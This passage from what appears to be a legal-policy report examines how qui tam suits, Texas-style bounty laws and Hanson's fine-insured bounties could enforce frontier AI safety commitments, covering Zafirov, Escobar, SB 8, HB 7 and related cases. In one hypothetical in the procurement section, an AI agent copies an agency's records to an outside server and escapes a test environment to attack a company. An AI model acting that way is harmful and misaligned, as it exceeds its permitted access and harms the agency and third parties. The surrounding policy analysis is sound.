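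The Court found that Stevens had standing anyway, because the Act transfers part of the government's claim to the relator. The law has long allowed such transfers. If a builder owes a homeowner $10,000 and the homeowner sells the debt to a collector, the collector can sue even though the builder never harmed the collector. The relator likewise holds a share of the government's claim and can rely on the government's injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* describes relators as standing in the government's shoes. The Court also gave weight to history, since qui tam suits were common in England and the first American Congresses authorised several kinds.

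A relator therefore has a share in an injured party's claim, which the conservation group in *Lujan* lacked. Stevens still lost because the Court held that relators cannot sue a state under the Act. The Court also expressly left open whether the Constitution allows private people to bring such suits for the government at all.

### The objection that relators exercise executive power

Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how the government must appoint its officers. Critics argue that qui tam suits violate all three provisions. A relator decides whom to sue in the name of the United States, yet nobody in the government chose her and the president cannot dismiss her.

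Dr Clarissa Zafirov brought the case that has tested this objection furthest. In 2019, she accused several related companies and her employer, a Florida medical group, of submitting false diagnosis codes to Medicare. The government declined to join. After almost five years of litigation, the defendants argued that her suit was unconstitutional, and on 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed.

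Mizelle applied a test from *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), which defines an officer as someone who exercises significant authority under federal law and occupies a "continuing" position. She compared a relator's authority with that of special prosecutors and election commissioners. She also held that an "office of relator" exists whether or not anyone fills it. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, Mizelle wrote that Zafirov had "appointed herself," which she was not allowed to do.

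Three judges on the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. They held that a relator does not occupy a continuing position, relying on two nineteenth-century cases in which the Supreme Court found that the men involved were not officers. One was a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined, and the other was a merchant whom customs officials called in to value particular goods. Relators resemble them because they serve for a single case and receive at most one payment, taken from the recovery, rather than a government salary.

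The defendants' best precedent was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though she had only one investigation to complete. The appeals court answered that an independent counsel who resigned would have a successor, and that Alexia Morrison had taken over from someone else. A relator who gives up the case has no successor. If she dies, her estate can continue the case, but only on her behalf.

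This ruling does not resolve the harder part of the objection. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent the arguments about executive power and the president's duty to enforce the law back to the trial court. Winning on the word "continuing" may not help Zafirov there, because if a relator holds no office, the defendants can argue that someone entirely outside the government is exercising the president's power.

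The answer will probably depend on how much control the government keeps. It can take over a relator's case or settle it, and since *Polansky* it can have the case dismissed almost at will. Critics can reply that the government still has to ask a judge, and that in most declined cases it leaves every decision to the relator. The *Jackson* ruling helps defenders of the Act because it shows the government using its control. But that control also makes the Act a weak check on a government that does not want a developer sued. Giving relators more independence would make a qui tam law more useful to them, but also easier for a court to strike down.

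Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that every federal appeals court to rule on the constitutional objections has rejected them. The Third Circuit could become the exception. On 18 March 2026, it heard Janssen's appeal against a $1.64 billion verdict in a case that the government had declined to join. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that two of the three judges asked why the challengers had attacked the whole qui tam system instead of only the cases in which a relator proceeds without the government. A ruling limited to those cases would still take away most of relators' independence. The court has since sent the dispute to mediation, so a settlement could end it without a decision.

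Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Polansky* that there are substantial arguments against qui tam suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wanted the Court to consider the question in an appropriate case. The Court has since declined one petition that raised it, according to Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock*. There is no known petition in Zafirov's case. The usual 90-day filing period ended on 30 November, although an extension or a rehearing request would have moved that deadline. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*, Supreme Court review is less likely because the appeals courts agree and part of the case has gone back to the trial court.

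### False statements about AI sold to the government

No publicly known suit under the Act concerns an AI developer's statements about safety, though one could be under seal. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) calls AI contracts a "new frontier" for relators and predicts that most cases will concern exaggerated claims about what a model can do.

Cybersecurity offers the nearest precedent. The government reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million in fiscal 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). One began when two former members of Georgia Tech's security team filed a suit that the government later joined. The suit alleged that a university laboratory doing military research had gone without antivirus software, and that the university had sent the Pentagon a security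 score that did not describe any real system handling Pentagon data. The case settled for $875,000, and the government did not have to wait for a hacker to exploit the weakness. A false security score is not very different from a false report that a developer has assessed its model.

The engineer would have to prove that the certification was false, that the developer knew it was false, and that the falsehood was material to payment. The Supreme Court explained materiality in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, which billed the public insurer for particular services without disclosing that it used unlicensed and unsupervised staff. The Court held that a bill with no express lie can still be a misleading half-truth, but only if the omission concerns a requirement that matters to payment.

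The Court called this a "demanding" standard. A requirement is not material merely because the contract labels it a condition of payment or because the government could have refused to pay. The best evidence is what the government does when it learns of similar breaches. The requirement is probably material if the government usually refuses to pay, but payment in full despite knowledge of the breach is strong evidence against the relator. The engineer's case would be much weaker if the agency kept buying a model after reading that its developer had skipped an assessment.

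She could also have trouble proving knowledge if the promise was vague. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, not on whether its lawyers can later find a reasonable interpretation. If a developer blamed ambiguous wording in its framework, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, its internal messages would be crucial because they could show how its staff understood the promise at the time.

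Federal purchasing rules now contain some terms that relators could use. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies that buy language models to ask for a model card or similar document, which often describes the model's risks, safeguards and test results. It also tells agencies to identify relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warns that this phrase could trigger liability under the Act. As Hickok (2026) points out, the memorandum allows vendors to evaluate themselves, so agencies have to rely heavily on what vendors tell them.

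The memorandum is still a poor basis for a case about catastrophic risk. Its requirements are meant to make models truthful and ideologically neutral, so it would better support a case against a developer that hid the results of a political bias test than one against a developer that skipped a loss-of-control assessment. The memorandum does not bind agencies when they buy national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Under *Escobar*, the word "material" in a contract would also do little to prove materiality if agencies never withheld payment over violations.

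A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, a standard that replaced much stricter wording about bias, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A relator would struggle to prove that a developer had not made reasonable efforts. The duties to report problems are more precise. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that a contractor has 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data, and the same time to report a material violation of the clause after learning of it.

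Suppose an AI agent copies an agency's records to an outside server, and the developer finds out but sends its next monthly invoice without telling the agency. A relator could argue that the invoice was a half-truth of the kind the Court described in *Escobar*, and the agency would have an obvious reason to care. If the agent had instead escaped from the developer's own test environment and attacked a private company without putting government data at risk, this duty to report incidents would not apply.

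Many agencies buy AI through a reseller, which may repeat a developer's false statement without knowing it is false. The developer can still be liable, because the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to submit a false claim. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) notes that subcontractors can be liable too.

Calculating the government's loss would be difficult. Suppose an agency pays $20 million for the unassessed model in 12 monthly instalments. If a jury decides that the model was worth $5 million less without the assessment, the developer owes $15 million after tripling. The engineer would receive between $2.25 million and $3.75 million if the government had joined the case. But if the model worked well, the jury may find no loss. The developer would then owe only penalties of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each of the 12 invoices,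 or about $170,000 to $340,000 in total.

### Why breaking a frontier AI rule is not enough

A developer that skips a promised assessment may violate SB 53 without making a false claim, because it may sell only to private customers or may have told its agency customers nothing about its framework. A general promise in the contract to obey all applicable laws would probably not be enough to establish liability, because *Escobar* requires proof that this particular breach mattered to the government's decision to pay.

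Federal agencies may care little whether a vendor obeys a state's frontier AI law. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum suggests that agencies may ask vendors to disclose changes they made to a model to comply with the rules of any non-federal government. This request treats compliance with state law as a possible source of bias, and a developer could cite it as evidence that the agency was not paying for compliance with SB 53.

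The bans on private suits in New York and Illinois would not block a relator who could prove a false claim. In a case about drug prices, the Ninth Circuit held that a relator can sue under the False Claims Act even if the pricing law allegedly broken gives private parties no right to sue. The court reasoned that the relator was enforcing the False Claims Act, not the pricing law, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments In $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*. An engineer could likewise use a breach of New York's law as evidence that a statement to a federal agency was false.

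### What an AI qui tam law would have to contain

Congress could make the existing Act more useful without creating a new kind of suit. It could require every developer that sells to the government to certify, for each model, that it has followed its safety framework, and bar agencies from paying without that certification. If agencies refused payment when they found a breach, relators would have the evidence of materiality that *Escobar* requires. The requirement would still reach only developers that sell to the government.

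To cover the others, a legislature would have to let relators sue for the penalty a developer owes for breaking the frontier AI rule itself. The statute would need to make that penalty the government's claim, authorise a private person to sue for it in the government's name, and give that person a share. In federal court, the relator would have to show that *Stevens* extends to a breach that cost the government no money.

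*Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010) supports that extension. A federal statute then let anyone sue a company that put false patent markings on its products and keep half the penalty. A patent lawyer sued over bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. A federal appeals court held that the violation itself had injured the United States, and that Congress had assigned part of the government's claim to the lawyer. Hundreds of similar suits followed, many over harmless mistakes. In 2011, a federal judge in Ohio held the statute unconstitutional because it gave the government too little control over the suits, and later that year Congress reserved the penalty for the government.

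An AI statute would therefore need the controls that the patent law lacked, including a sealed complaint, time for the government to investigate, and government power to take over or dismiss the case. A state would have more freedom to write such a statute, since Article II restricts only federal law. The state's own constitution might impose similar limits, but California already lets workers sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf.

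The reward would also have to be worth the risk. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million, so a relator's 15 to 30% share would be at most $150,000 to $300,000 for one violation, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career. The same share of a $100 million penalty, which the federal FRONTIER Act would allow for a long violation, would be $15 million to $30 million. A sum that large would attract relators, but also weak cases brought in the hope of a settlement. The legislature would also have to decide whether an engineer could sign away her claim in a severance agreement.

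A legislature would then have to choose between insiders and outside watchdogs. The False Claims Act generally stops a relator from suing over allegations that have already appeared in the news or in a federal report, unless she is an original source of the information or the government opposes dismissal. A group like the Midas Project could therefore lose its right to sue if it published its findings before giving them to the government. Still, outsiders known as data miners, who search data for signs of fraud, have filed nearly half of all qui tam suits since 2024, according to Law360's *With Data and AI, Whistleblowers Set Off an FCA Tidal Wave*. They have far less data to search in AI, where a safety assessment leaves no trail of payments and only the developer may know whether it took place. A legislature that mainly wants the insider's evidence could have an agency pay for it and let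 the government decide whether to sue.

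## The Texas statutes that pay uninjured plaintiffs

In 2021, Texas passed a law that pays people to sue over abortions they had no part in. It is the leading modern example of a law that authorizes bounty suits, and legislators could apply the same design to other rules, including those on frontier AI.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Heartbeat Act*, known as SB 8, forbids doctors to perform an abortion once they can detect cardiac activity, usually at about six weeks of pregnancy. Anyone except a state or local official can sue a doctor who breaks the rule, a person who knowingly helps, or a person who intends to do either. Nobody can sue the patient. A plaintiff who wins gets a court order against further violations, at least $10,000 for each abortion, and legal fees. A defendant who wins generally gets no fees. Plaintiffs who live in Texas can sue in their home county, and the defendant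 cannot move the case without the plaintiff's consent.

Texas officials may not enforce SB 8, threaten to enforce it or intervene in a private suit. The frontier AI laws take the opposite approach.

### Challenging the law before anyone sued

When SB 8 took effect on 1 September 2021, *Roe v. Wade* still protected abortion at six weeks. A clinic can normally ask a federal court to block such a law in advance. States are immune from most suits in federal court, but under *Ex parte Young* (1908) people can sue the official who would enforce an unconstitutional law against them. SB 8 left no obvious official to sue, and a clinic could not sue everyone who might one day claim $10,000.

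The same problem had already defeated a clinic's challenge to Lubbock's abortion ban, which also relied on private suits for enforcement. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that the judge dismissed the case because a ruling for the clinic could not remedy its injury. An order against the city would not have stopped private plaintiffs from suing.

In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), abortion providers challenged SB 8 by suing a state judge, a court clerk, the attorney general, medical licensing officials and an anti-abortion activist. The Supreme Court let them proceed only against the licensing officials, and SB 8 stayed in effect (Howe, 2021, *Court leaves Texas’ six-week abortion ban in effect*). A majority held that judges and clerks handle disputes between other people and so are not the clinics' opponents. The attorney general had no power to enforce SB 8, and the activist had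 sworn that he would not sue.

Eight justices thought that the licensing officials might discipline doctors who broke SB 8. In March 2022, the Texas Supreme Court unanimously held that the officials could not, which effectively ended the case, according to *PRO-LIFE WIN*, an article by the anti-abortion group Live Action. Providers could still argue that SB 8 was unconstitutional, but only as a defence after someone sued them. SB 8 also discouraged early challenges by making losing challengers and their lawyers pay the other side's fees.

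State courts looked more promising for the law's challengers. Planned Parenthood and others brought 14 cases against Texas Right to Life, which had announced plans to sue under SB 8. In December 2021, trial judge David Peeples ruled that the law violated the Texas constitution by letting uninjured people sue, punishing defendants without due process and giving enforcement power to private persons. In January 2026, an appeals court held that the challengers had standing. According to TCJL, a Texas business group that follows civil litigation, the court treated Texas Right to Life's promise not to sue anyone who complied with SB 8 as a threat to sue everyone else.

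After five years of litigation, the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the case on 20 November 2026 without deciding whether SB 8's bounty was valid. The court found "no justiciable controversy," as Davidson (2026) reported in *Texas Supreme Court dismisses case over Heartbeat Act*. The challengers had asked for a dismissal. The four-year deadline for suits had passed, and they argued that no doctor had performed a prohibited abortion since a stricter ban took effect in 2022, according to HPPR's *State Supreme Court dismisses case related to Texas Heartbeat Act* (2026).

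### Strangers who sued a doctor

In September 2021, Alan Braid, a doctor in San Antonio, performed an abortion after the six-week limit and announced it in a newspaper. Strangers from other states sued him. One of them, Felipe Gomez of Illinois, wanted to give Braid a chance to test the law. "I don't have a difference with the defendant," he told the Chicago Tribune, according to Law & Crime.

Judge Aaron Haas dismissed *Gomez v. Braid* on 8 December 2022, holding that people with no connection to an abortion, and no harm from it, lack standing to sue. He based the ruling on the Texas constitution, which he read as requiring proof of injury, according to KFF Health News' *In Major Test Of Texas Law, Abortion Doctor Prevails*. In *Texas Court Rejects Vigilante Lawsuit Against Doctor*, the Center for Reproductive Rights, which represented Braid, called the ruling an important precedent. But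 a trial judge's decision does not bind other Texas courts, so another judge could still award $10,000 to an uninjured plaintiff.

Texas courts derive their standing rule partly from a clause in the state constitution that promises every person a remedy "for an injury done him." Defenders of SB 8 can cite *Scott v. Board of Adjustment* (1966), in which the Texas Supreme Court accepted that legislators may let taxpayers sue without a loss of their own. But the defendant in that case was a public body, not a private doctor.

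Other states give legislators more room to let uninjured plaintiffs sue. North Carolina once let political candidates sue over advertisements that did not properly identify their sponsors. In *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021), the state's supreme court held that a candidate could sue under that law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The ruling is encouraging for a plaintiff who complains that an AI developer has not published a safety framework, although the law gave the right to sue only to rival candidates.

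The three states with frontier AI laws, California, Illinois and New York, also differ on whether plaintiffs must show an injury. California's constitution lacks the federal injury requirement, but its courts normally expect plaintiffs to have some personal interest, so a bounty law there should state clearly that they need none. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a boy sue an amusement park that had taken his thumbprint without the required consent, even though he had suffered no further harm. Someone with no connection to an AI developer would have a weaker case than the boy, who was enforcing a right over his own body. New York's courts generally require an injury in fact, so a bounty law would be riskier there.

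### The $100,000 award in HB 7

In 2025, Texas passed a second bounty law, this one against people who supply abortion pills. The *Woman and Child Protection Act* (HB 7) sets a minimum award of $100,000 for each violation. The woman who received the pills and certain relatives of the unborn child, including the father, can keep all of it. An unrelated plaintiff keeps $10,000 and must hold the rest for a charity that does not pay or otherwise benefit the plaintiff or the plaintiff's family.

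HB 7 is meant to avoid the standing problem that defeated Gomez. It calls the plaintiff a qui tam relator, to whom Texas assigns its own claim, following the reasoning of *Vermont Agency v. Stevens*. Unlike the False Claims Act, however, HB 7 assigns the state's whole claim, pays the state nothing and forbids officials to intervene. It is therefore a bounty statute in substance, and more open than the False Claims Act to the objection that it gives public power to private people.

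The first private suit to cite HB 7 does not test that objection, because the plaintiff alleges a loss of his own. Jerry Rodriguez, a Texan, had sued Remy Coeytaux, a California doctor, over pills that Rodriguez's girlfriend took in 2024 and 2025. Rodriguez says he was the father. He added a claim under HB 7 in February 2026, according to KSAT's *Ken Paxton suing California doctor in second lawsuit citing Texas abortion pill* (2026). The pills arrived before HB 7 took effect on 4 December 2025, so he is using the law to seek an order against future deliveries and $100,000 for any later violation he finds.

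A suit filed in October 2026 comes closer. In her *Relator's Original Petition* (2026), a woman using the name Maria Puerto sued four people associated with the anti-abortion group Students for Life, one of whom had posted that they were ordering abortion pills undercover in Houston. Puerto wants $459,782, the estimated cost of raising her two children. Draeger-Mazer (2026) reports in *Texas woman sues anti-abortion group for ordering abortion pill* that she became a mother twice because she could not get an abortion in Texas. HB 7's wording would let an unrelated plaintiff keep only $10,000, and the defendants can argue that the law covers people who supply pills, not those who order them. There is no known ruling on her claim.

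Legislators cannot control who uses a bounty law. In this case, a woman harmed by the state's abortion ban is using the bounty law against supporters of the ban. A bounty for breaches of AI safety frameworks could likewise attract a developer that wants to delay a competitor.

### California's copy for firearms

The day after the ruling in *Whole Woman's Health*, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he wanted to use the Texas design against guns. The resulting law, SB 1327 (2022), lets private people sue for at least $10,000 per weapon when someone illegally makes, imports or sells assault weapons or untraceable "ghost guns."

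California also copied the rule that made unsuccessful challengers pay legal fees. In *Miller v. Bonta* (2022), federal judge Roger Benitez blocked that rule because it deterred people from going to court to defend their constitutional rights. The state's attorney general had declined to defend it. Benitez did not strike down the bounty, which will lapse if the US or Texas Supreme Court invalidates SB 8's bounty provisions as a whole. The Texas court dismissed its case without deciding that question, so California's bounty survives as well. No award under it has come to light.

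### Effects of suits and of the threat of suits

Few people sued under SB 8, but it changed what clinics did. In September 2021, the law's first month, Texas clinics performed 2,164 abortions, compared with 4,313 a year earlier, according to researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. No court had yet awarded anyone a bounty. The state's near-total ban cannot explain the drop because it took effect in 2022.

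Some doctors may have stopped because they obey the law, whoever enforces it, but the fear of suits seems to have mattered too. When a federal judge suspended SB 8 for two days that October, some clinics kept turning patients away. Under SB 8, a doctor who relies on a court ruling can still owe the bounty if a higher court later overturns it.

The threat also gave opponents of abortion a way to investigate. Sadie Weldon, a Texas resident, asked a court to let her question the deputy director of the Lilith Fund, which helps people pay for abortions, before deciding whether to sue. The fund sued Weldon in response, and she later dropped her request. In May 2026 the Texas Supreme Court revived her attempt to have the fund's suit dismissed (Martínez, 2026, *Texas Justices Revive Anti-SLAPP Bid In Abortion Fund Suit*). A bounty plaintiff's immunity from liability for suing is a separate question.

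Threats have had less effect on people outside Texas. Debra Lynch, who runs an abortion service in Delaware, kept treating Texans while the Texas attorney general was suing her, according to Delaware Public Media's *Texas drops suit against Delaware reproductive care provider* (2026). Delaware is one of more than 20 states with a "shield law," which protects providers from abortion-related actions by other states. FOX 26 Houston's *Paxton drops lawsuits against providers accused of illegally sending abortion pills* reported that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, dropped the suit in November 2026 and that his elected successor does not plan to continue such cases. Private plaintiffs can still use HB 7, so enforcement under a bounty law can continue even if a new attorney general stops suing, which is one of the better arguments for such laws.

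A large AI developer would fear a $10,000 award less than a clinic might. It would have more reason to fear an order delaying a release or a demand for its internal test results. It could also remove most of the threat by carrying out the assessments it had promised, whereas a clinic could comply with SB 8 only by giving up much of its work.

### A bounty clause for a frontier AI rule

Suppose a state wanted to add a bounty to its frontier AI law. An outline could look like this:

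- Any resident may sue a large developer that offers a model in the state without carrying out an assessment promised in its published framework.
- The plaintiff must first tell the developer and the attorney general which promise the developer broke, and wait 60 days. If the attorney general sues, the private claim ends.
- A court may order the assessment and must award $100,000 for each unassessed model, of which the plaintiff keeps $10,000 and the state receives the rest.
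- The first plaintiff to give proper notice has the only private claim over that model's assessment.
- The developer has the usual defences and can recover its legal fees if the suit was frivolous.

The right of uninjured residents to sue would probably survive in California but might fail in Texas. The state could strengthen it by assigning part of its own claim to the plaintiff. Unlike HB 7, the clause would leave the state with most of the money and the power to step in. This would also help answer Peeples's objection about private enforcement power.

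Due process limits how severe a fixed award can be. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the US Supreme Court upheld a $75 award for a 66-cent overcharge on a train fare, and said that such awards fail only if they are wholly disproportionate to the offence. An award of $100,000 for each model should pass that test, but the same sum for each user might not. Due process also requires that a developer be able to tell what the law demands. When a promise is as ambiguous as the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a court should be able to decide what it means without making the developer pay for a reasonable mistake.

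SB 8 handles repeated suits badly. A doctor is protected from a second award for the same abortion only after paying the first in full, and a doctor who defeats one plaintiff can still be sued by another. Braid asked a federal court in Illinois to resolve the rival claims against him. Under the outline, only one resident could sue over each missing assessment, but a developer might arrange for a friend to give notice first and then settle cheaply. A judge would therefore need to approve any settlement, and another resident should be able to take over a case that the first plaintiff neglects.

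If Illinois adopted the clause, its courts could probably hear a case against a California company that offered the unassessed model to customers in Illinois. The US Supreme Court allowed comparable suits over cars in *Ford v. Montana* (2021). In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of them in other states. Illinois would find it much harder to apply the clause to a model the company used only inside its San Francisco offices. Collecting the bounty could also be difficult, because states need not enforce one another's penalties and a California court might treat the bounty as a penalty. But a large developer is likely to have paying customers in Illinois, and an Illinois court could order them to pay the plaintiff from money they owe the company.

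Federal pre-emption would be the hardest problem to draft around. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and it overrode the state-law duty to follow a framework, plaintiffs could no longer collect the bounty for breaches of that duty. HB 7 reflects this limit by ruling out suits that conflict with certain federal laws. A state could copy SB 8 and bar its officials from enforcing the rule, which would make it harder for developers to challenge the rule in advance. But a developer could still raise pre-emption as a defence once sued, and the state would have given up the attorney general's investigations and subpoenas.

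## Fine-insured bounties and rewards for information

The Texas laws pay people to sue but do little to ensure that a losing defendant can pay. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a fuller system called fine-insured bounties, in which private bounty hunters catch offenders and insurers guarantee the fines. Supporters have since applied the idea to AI. Rewards for information are a milder alternative.

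### Hanson's proposal

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, an essay about ordinary crime, Hanson proposes that private bounty hunters take over the work of police and prosecutors, while the state still decides what counts as an offence and who is guilty. The state would set a fine and a bounty for each offence. A hunter who gathered evidence at their own expense and proved the case in court would receive the bounty, paid out of the fine.

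Most people could not afford a fine large enough to deter a serious crime. Hanson would therefore require everyone to carry insurance that covers at least a few million dollars in fines. The insurer loses money when a court convicts a client, so it has a reason to keep clients from committing crimes. In *Who Vouches For You?*, he suggests that clients could lower their premiums by accepting a curfew, letting the insurer read their emails or agreeing to go to prison if convicted.

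Hanson's main complaint about public enforcement is that police officers and prosecutors protect one another and ignore offences that don't interest them. Under his system, anyone could collect a bounty for exposing anyone else, including another bounty hunter.

The Extinction Bounties website promotes fine-insured bounties for AI. One of its essays, *The Hook*, introduces the idea with a $1,000 fine for littering, paid to whoever first reports the litterer. In this example, people would soon set up cameras to catch litterers, and insurers would start selling cover against the fine. In one early hypothetical version for AI, Arkansas would impose a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and pay the money to whoever reported them. The more colleagues a researcher had, the more people could collect the fine by reporting them.

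These proposals mostly treat developing frontier AI as the offence. The same method could enforce a narrower rule, such as the duty to carry out a promised assessment.

### A $60 million fine and its insurance

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by skipping its loss-of-control assessment and releasing a model a few weeks early. If it cares only about money, it will comply when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $20 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter the developer even if the attorney general caught every violation.

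In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson calculates the fine by dividing the harm from an offence by the chance of catching the offender, then adding the cost of enforcement. Suppose a developer's decision to skip a required assessment causes $25 million of expected harm, bounty hunters catch half of all such violations, and enforcement costs $10 million per case. The fine would be $60 million. The developer's expected fine would be $30 million, which gives it a reason to carry out the assessment.

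The bounty is meant to raise the chance of detection. Without one, perhaps only one violation in five would be detected, and the expected fine would be $12 million, which is too low. A $15 million bounty might raise the chance to one in two by persuading enough engineers and auditors to come forward.

To set a premium, an insurer would estimate how likely the developer is to break the rule. If it puts the chance at 4% a year, its expected payout is 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million, and it might charge $1.5 million to cover its costs and make a profit. If the developer gives it access to test logs, the insurer might lower its estimate to 1%, which would cut the expected payout to $300,000.

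But a fully insured developer could skip the assessment at the insurer's expense. To deter the developer in this example, the policy would have to leave it paying more than $40 million of the fine. Hanson proposes that the insurer pay the court if the client doesn't, and then punish the client as their contract allows. California would have to change its law to permit this, because it bars insurers from covering wilful wrongdoing, which includes deliberately skipping an assessment.

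### Insurers as monitors

Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* argues that insurers would supervise developers better than a regulator could. Insurers would turn away applicants who seemed dangerous and demand logs or live monitoring from the rest. A developer with nothing to hide would agree to this in return for a lower premium, so declining would look suspicious. The essay cites aviation as a precedent, crediting insurers with pressing airlines to adopt weather radar, flight recorders and better engines.

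Aviation also had government safety rules and public investigations of crashes, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed. Aviation insurers could also learn from a long record of accidents, which does not exist for AI disasters. An insurer of fines would have an easier job, though, because it would only have to estimate how likely a developer is to break a particular rule and get caught. A bigger difficulty is that only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an insurer could not spread the risk over thousands of customers, as it could with littering fines.

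Insurers might also prefer not to know about their clients' violations. A commenter on *Who Vouches For You?* pointed out that an insurer loses money only if a court convicts its client, so it has "every reason to help you get away with a crime." It could, for example, avoid collecting records that a hunter might later use in court. A short story in Extinction Bounties' essay unintentionally illustrates this. An insurer buys evidence that a company's building site is unsafe, uses it to warn a client who is about to work there, and keeps it in a vault instead of telling the authorities. A frontier AI law could require insurers to report violations they discover, but developers would then be less willing to show insurers their logs.

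### Too much enforcement or too little

Economists were debating paid private enforcement long before Hanson. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that private enforcers should keep the whole fine. Their main argument was that this would prevent bribery. A police officer gains much less from an arrest than the offender loses, so both can profit from a bribe. An enforcer who would receive the entire fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. They also proposed that an enforcer who lost a case should pay the defendant's legal costs.

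Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private enforcers would investigate too much. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a sensible government sets high fines and catches relatively few people. In the example above, an agency could keep the expected fine at $30 million by fining developers $300 million and catching one violation in ten. Private enforcers who could collect $300 million per violation would investigate much harder. If they caught six violations in ten, the expected fine would rise to $180 million, and they would have spent far more than the agency.

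Taxing the hunters' income would reduce the excess. But the hunter would then receive less than the offender pays, which would bring back the opportunity for bribery that Becker and Stigler wanted to remove. Hanson's system has the same weakness because he wants the bounty to be much smaller than the fine.

Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency and acknowledged that a real agency might do worse. They also noted that England relied on private enforcement for centuries, paying bounties for convictions and splitting many fines between the Crown and the enforcer, before gradually abandoning the system in the nineteenth century.

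Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached the opposite conclusion for the most harmful offences. If an offence does enormous damage, society should deter nearly everyone from committing it. But private enforcers depend on fines for income, and successful deterrence leaves few fines to collect. Suppose bounty hunters spend $40 million a year watching AI developers and receive the whole $60 million fine for each conviction. They can cover their costs only if they catch developers breaking the rule about twice every three years. A higher fine would reduce the number of convictions they need, but only up to the limit of what developers can pay. A tax-funded public agency can keep watching even when nobody breaks the rule.

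Polinsky's argument fits frontier AI rules well, because a breach could contribute to a disaster and there are few companies to fine. But it applies mainly to professional bounty hunters, who would have to pay for their investigations. An engineer who learns at work that an assessment was skipped spends almost nothing to find out, so a bounty can attract her even if violations are rare. Polinsky also found that when competing private enforcers work more cheaply than the government, paying them a sum different from the fine can produce the best result. Under a frontier AI rule, the government could add public money to the bounty.

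### Bribery, false accusation and delay

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* imagines a hunter who finds a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million. If the laboratory pays the hunter $15 million to keep quiet, it saves $35 million and the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty. Another essay on the site, *Compare and Contrast*, describes the bounty as close to 100% of the fine, which would leave almost nothing to bargain over. Hanson gives a reason to keep the bounty lower. Competition would push hunters' spending up towards the size of the bounty, so if the bounty nearly equalled the fine, the hunting would do more damage than the offence, and legalising the offence might be better.

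Hanson thinks bribery would often fail anyway. The offender can't be sure that nobody else has the evidence, that the hunter isn't recording the conversation, or that the hunter won't ask for more money later. If the fine is more than about three times the bounty, however, he would ban such deals and most other contact between hunters and insurers. He might tolerate them when an amateur finds evidence by chance, since amateurs spend little on hunting and the offender still pays something.

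An employee, who is an amateur in Hanson's sense, is the person most likely to know about a skipped assessment. Allowing the developer to pay her privately to stay silent would be a mistake, because the model would remain in use without the assessment and the public would not find out. The developer could easily disguise the payment as severance.

An offender could also collect the bounty, directly or through a friend. Landes and Posner warned that this could cancel most of the punishment. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* accepts that doing this could make sense, but only once. Under Hanson's simpler rule, an offender who confesses quickly pays a lower fine and nobody gets a bounty. If the offense was skipping an assessment, the reduction should also depend on the developer completing that assessment.

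Bounties risk encouraging false accusations because a hunter is paid for a conviction whether or not the accused is guilty. Extinction Bounties replies that a hunter who can't prove the case gets nothing. Landes and Posner similarly thought framing an innocent person would usually be a bad investment, because true claims are easier to prove. They saw no good evidence that private enforcers would do it more often than public ones. In 1754, however, a constable named Joseph Cox exposed a London gang, led by Stephen Macdaniel, that had lured young men into staged robberies to collect the rewards for convicting them.

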